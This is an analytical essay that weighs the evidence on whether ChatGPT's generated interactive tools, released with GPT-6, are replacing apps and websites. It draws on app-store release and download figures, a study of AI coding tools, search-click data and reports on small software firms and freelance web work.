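虎嗅网 reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users when OpenAI released GPT-6 to all of them. This figure measures how many people the feature could reach, but actual use could be much lower. The share of users who use a generated tool in a given week could be 1%, or about 12 million people, or it could be 20%, or about 240 million.

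A count of generated tools wouldn't by itself show how often they replace apps and websites, because ChatGPT may add a calculator that the user didn't request and never touches. To measure replacement, OpenAI would have to count the people who used a tool to finish a task and find out whether they would otherwise have opened an app, used a spreadsheet or done nothing.

Most users probably have the free version. AppSo's *AI正在制造App过剩时代* ("AI is creating an age of too many apps"), which summarizes data from the investment firm a16z, reports that about 3% of US consumers personally paid for AI in early 2026, and 5.9% of those aged 18 to 24. Whether generated tools replace apps and websites may therefore depend more on the quality of tools made by Luna, the model on the Free and Go plans, than on the quality of those made by Sol.

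The closest survey evidence is about published websites. *Small business owners are ditching web developers for AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 53% of small business owners make websites themselves with AI, and that AI website builders saved owners an average of $850. The survey apparently comes from Bluehost, a web hosting company that benefits when people make their own sites. These owners are using AI in place of a developer, but their businesses still have websites for customers to visit.

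### App releases and downloads

Developers have recently been releasing more new apps, which one might not expect if people were abandoning apps. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* cites estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024 and then began to rise sharply. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) gives the totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026. Downloads have grown much less, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) and TechSpot.

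| Period | New App Store apps | Change from a year earlier | Change in all App Store downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 600,000 | +30% | +3% |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% | Not reported |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | About +100% | +2% |

Subtracting the first quarter from the half-year total leaves about 324,000 new apps for April to June, so releases were still accelerating. Other estimates also show growth, though the amounts differ. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), dated 5 December, before the year had ended, reports a 24% rise, from 448,000 new apps in 2024 to 557,000 in 2025.

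*App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* contrasts this growth with earlier predictions that chatbots would replace many standalone apps. But the number of releases doesn't measure how much people use apps. AI coding tools have made apps cheaper to produce, so their number could rise even while each one loses users. TechSpot attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Some of them could also be making tools in a chat now.

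Downloads are a better measure of demand, and they were still growing slightly in the first half of 2026. But that was before Intelligent UI, and a large change in one kind of app could barely affect the total. If simple calculators made up 1% of downloads and ChatGPT took a quarter of those, total downloads would fall by only 0.25%. Someone who already has a bill splitter on their phone could also stop using it without affecting downloads.

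A more useful comparison would track how many people download simple utilities, and how often they open them, before and after October 2026. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* provides part of the baseline. In the first quarter of 2026, utilities rose within the top five categories for new releases, and productivity apps entered the top five. Developers were thus making more apps of the kind that generated tools might replace.

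### Why more code has not meant much more use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens after software is written and before people use it. They combined public records from GitHub with internal Microsoft data on more than 100,000 developers. They looked at three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

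Developers may be unusually active when they adopt AI, so simply comparing their work before and after could mislead. The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group was using AI privately. As a check, they applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features. Activity jumped when developers subscribed, but the increase did not last. After developers adopted supervised agents, the increase persisted for the 30 weeks of the study.

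The table shows the increase from each generation of tools. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a version packaged for people to use.

| AI tool | Commits | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +14% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +109% | +26% | +20% |
| Agents working alone | +34% | +14% | Not measured |
| Total, as rounded in the study | +180% | +50% | +30% |

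The totals for commits and releases cover slightly different tools. Agents working alone couldn't publish releases, so the researchers counted their effect on releases as zero. Excluding those agents, the increase in commits is about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases. The effect on releases could be somewhat larger than 30% if the agents' work helped developers finish more products.

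Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human work, such as checking code. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A while human work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of:

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on the previous one, and ρ reflects how easily extra output can replace human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are about 0.75 for θ and −3 for ρ. As A grows, A⁻³ approaches zero, which leaves G = 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. So even unlimited code would increase the next stage's output by only 59%, unless people did more work there or AI helped with that stage too. Agents help with several stages, which is one reason their effects are larger than autocomplete's.

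#### What happened in the app stores

Demirer and colleagues then examined four software marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Google Play and the Chrome Web Store also gained apps or extensions, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. The researchers then added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months. They counted downloads for Android and Chrome, but used ratings for iPhone apps because they couldn't see downloads. Total use was flat or falling in all three stores.

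A growing share of the new apps had almost no audience. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. For Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. The new apps may have been worse, or people may have had trouble finding them among so many others, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

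Demirer and colleagues also conclude that the new apps were not meeting people's needs better, but the falling share of apps with at least ten ratings doesn't fully establish that. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while that share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. More people might have found a niche app that suited them, even though most new apps had hardly any users.

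#### Why this says little about tools for one person

A holiday budget that a family makes in ChatGPT never enters an app store, so it does not count toward releases or downloads even if they use it every day of the trip. An app with one satisfied user would also count as a failure by the measures in this study, even if it was made for only that person.

The study also excludes Lovable and Replit because they mainly serve people who aren't developers, and it doesn't cover software that companies make only for their own staff. Its data end in early 2026, before Intelligent UI. It is good evidence that more code from developers does not automatically produce more software that the public uses, but it doesn't show whether people benefit from private tools.

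The explanation for the gap may even favour private tools, because they avoid much of the human work that slows commercial software. The family doesn't need a colleague's code review, an app-store listing or a way to attract users. They still have to explain what they want and check the totals, and those tasks could become the new limits.

### Whether people still visit websites

One study relevant to websites dates from March 2025, more than a year before Intelligent UI, when the Pew Research Center followed the Google searches of 900 US adults. According to Karo, who writes a newsletter about making products, users clicked a search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of the visits that had one.

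These were text summaries in Google Search, not interactive tools in ChatGPT. The summaries also may not have caused the whole gap in clicks. Google may show them more often for questions with short answers, such as how long to boil an egg, and people might click less after those searches even without a summary.

Karo argues that interactive answers give people one less reason to visit websites. People can already ask a chatbot instead of searching, or read a summary instead of opening a result. An interactive tool can also let them complete the task. In Karo's example, someone asks how many paid subscribers newsletter writers gain each month. ChatGPT finds reports from several writers and turns their figures into a chart. The user can compare the figures without opening any of the reports, and may never learn who wrote them if the chart has no links.

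A chart can include links, as Karo acknowledges, but the user may no longer need to follow them. Someone who reads that a mortgage costs $1,500 a month might still visit a bank's calculator to try a larger deposit. If ChatGPT supplies a working calculator with the answer, they can do that in the chat. Websites whose main attraction is a simple calculator or converter may therefore lose more visits than they did to text summaries. A tool can also use a newspaper's reporting without giving the reader a reason to see the article.

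Karo published this argument two days after the release and hoped that someone would find a flaw in it. It is a prediction and includes no measurements of lost traffic. A direct test would compare the change in visits to calculator pages after October 2026 with the change for similar pages that ChatGPT can't easily turn into tools. Without that comparison, a fall in traffic could just as well come from changes in Google Search or fewer people looking for mortgages.

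### What happens to small software firms

Dai Kun, of the research firm Forrester, told 虎嗅网 that Intelligent UI would put pressure on many makers of simple subscription software, and on companies that put a fixed interface on another company's AI model. Their products include expense trackers, custom forms and dashboards. Dai did not expect all subscription software to disappear, and Yan said that business software still needs specialist knowledge and its own data. The article, published on 8 October, also lists complex processes, permissions and legal compliance as things a model can't easily replace.

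Yan also thought generated interfaces were too new and unproven for important business decisions, and advised companies to use them only for reference. Payroll software may therefore be harder to replace than a chart maker. Drawing a payslip is easy, but an employer also needs the correct tax rules, secure staff records and someone to take responsibility for errors.

The article's main example of a company under pressure is Jasper AI, which sells software for writing marketing copy and was once valued at $1.5 billion. As ChatGPT improved and added custom GPTs, Jasper faced a lower valuation and pressure to cut jobs. This happened before Intelligent UI, so it isn't evidence of the feature's effect. A valuation also reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can fall before any customers leave.

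AppSo similarly reports that general assistants have reduced the market for specialist tools such as the writing checker Grammarly. US revenue from productivity apps grew by about 100%, driven by assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. That growth doesn't show that the money came from Grammarly's customers, since some people may pay for both and others may never have paid for a writing tool.

Cancellations and renewals would be better evidence. If a firm's monthly customer losses rise from 2% to 3%, the share of its current customers who remain after a year falls from 78% to 69%. The increase is hard to notice in the first few weeks, so firms could be losing customers to generated tools before their published results show it. Firms would also have to ask why customers left, since some might cancel because of the price or switch to an ordinary competitor.

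The evidence of lost work is stronger for freelance web developers. Udinmwen reports that job postings for WordPress, PHP and HTML, three common technologies for making websites, fell by more than 50%. Job postings measure demand more directly than a share price or an analyst's forecast. But these clients needed websites that other people could visit, which Intelligent UI does not make, so any work freelancers lost probably went to website builders and coding agents.
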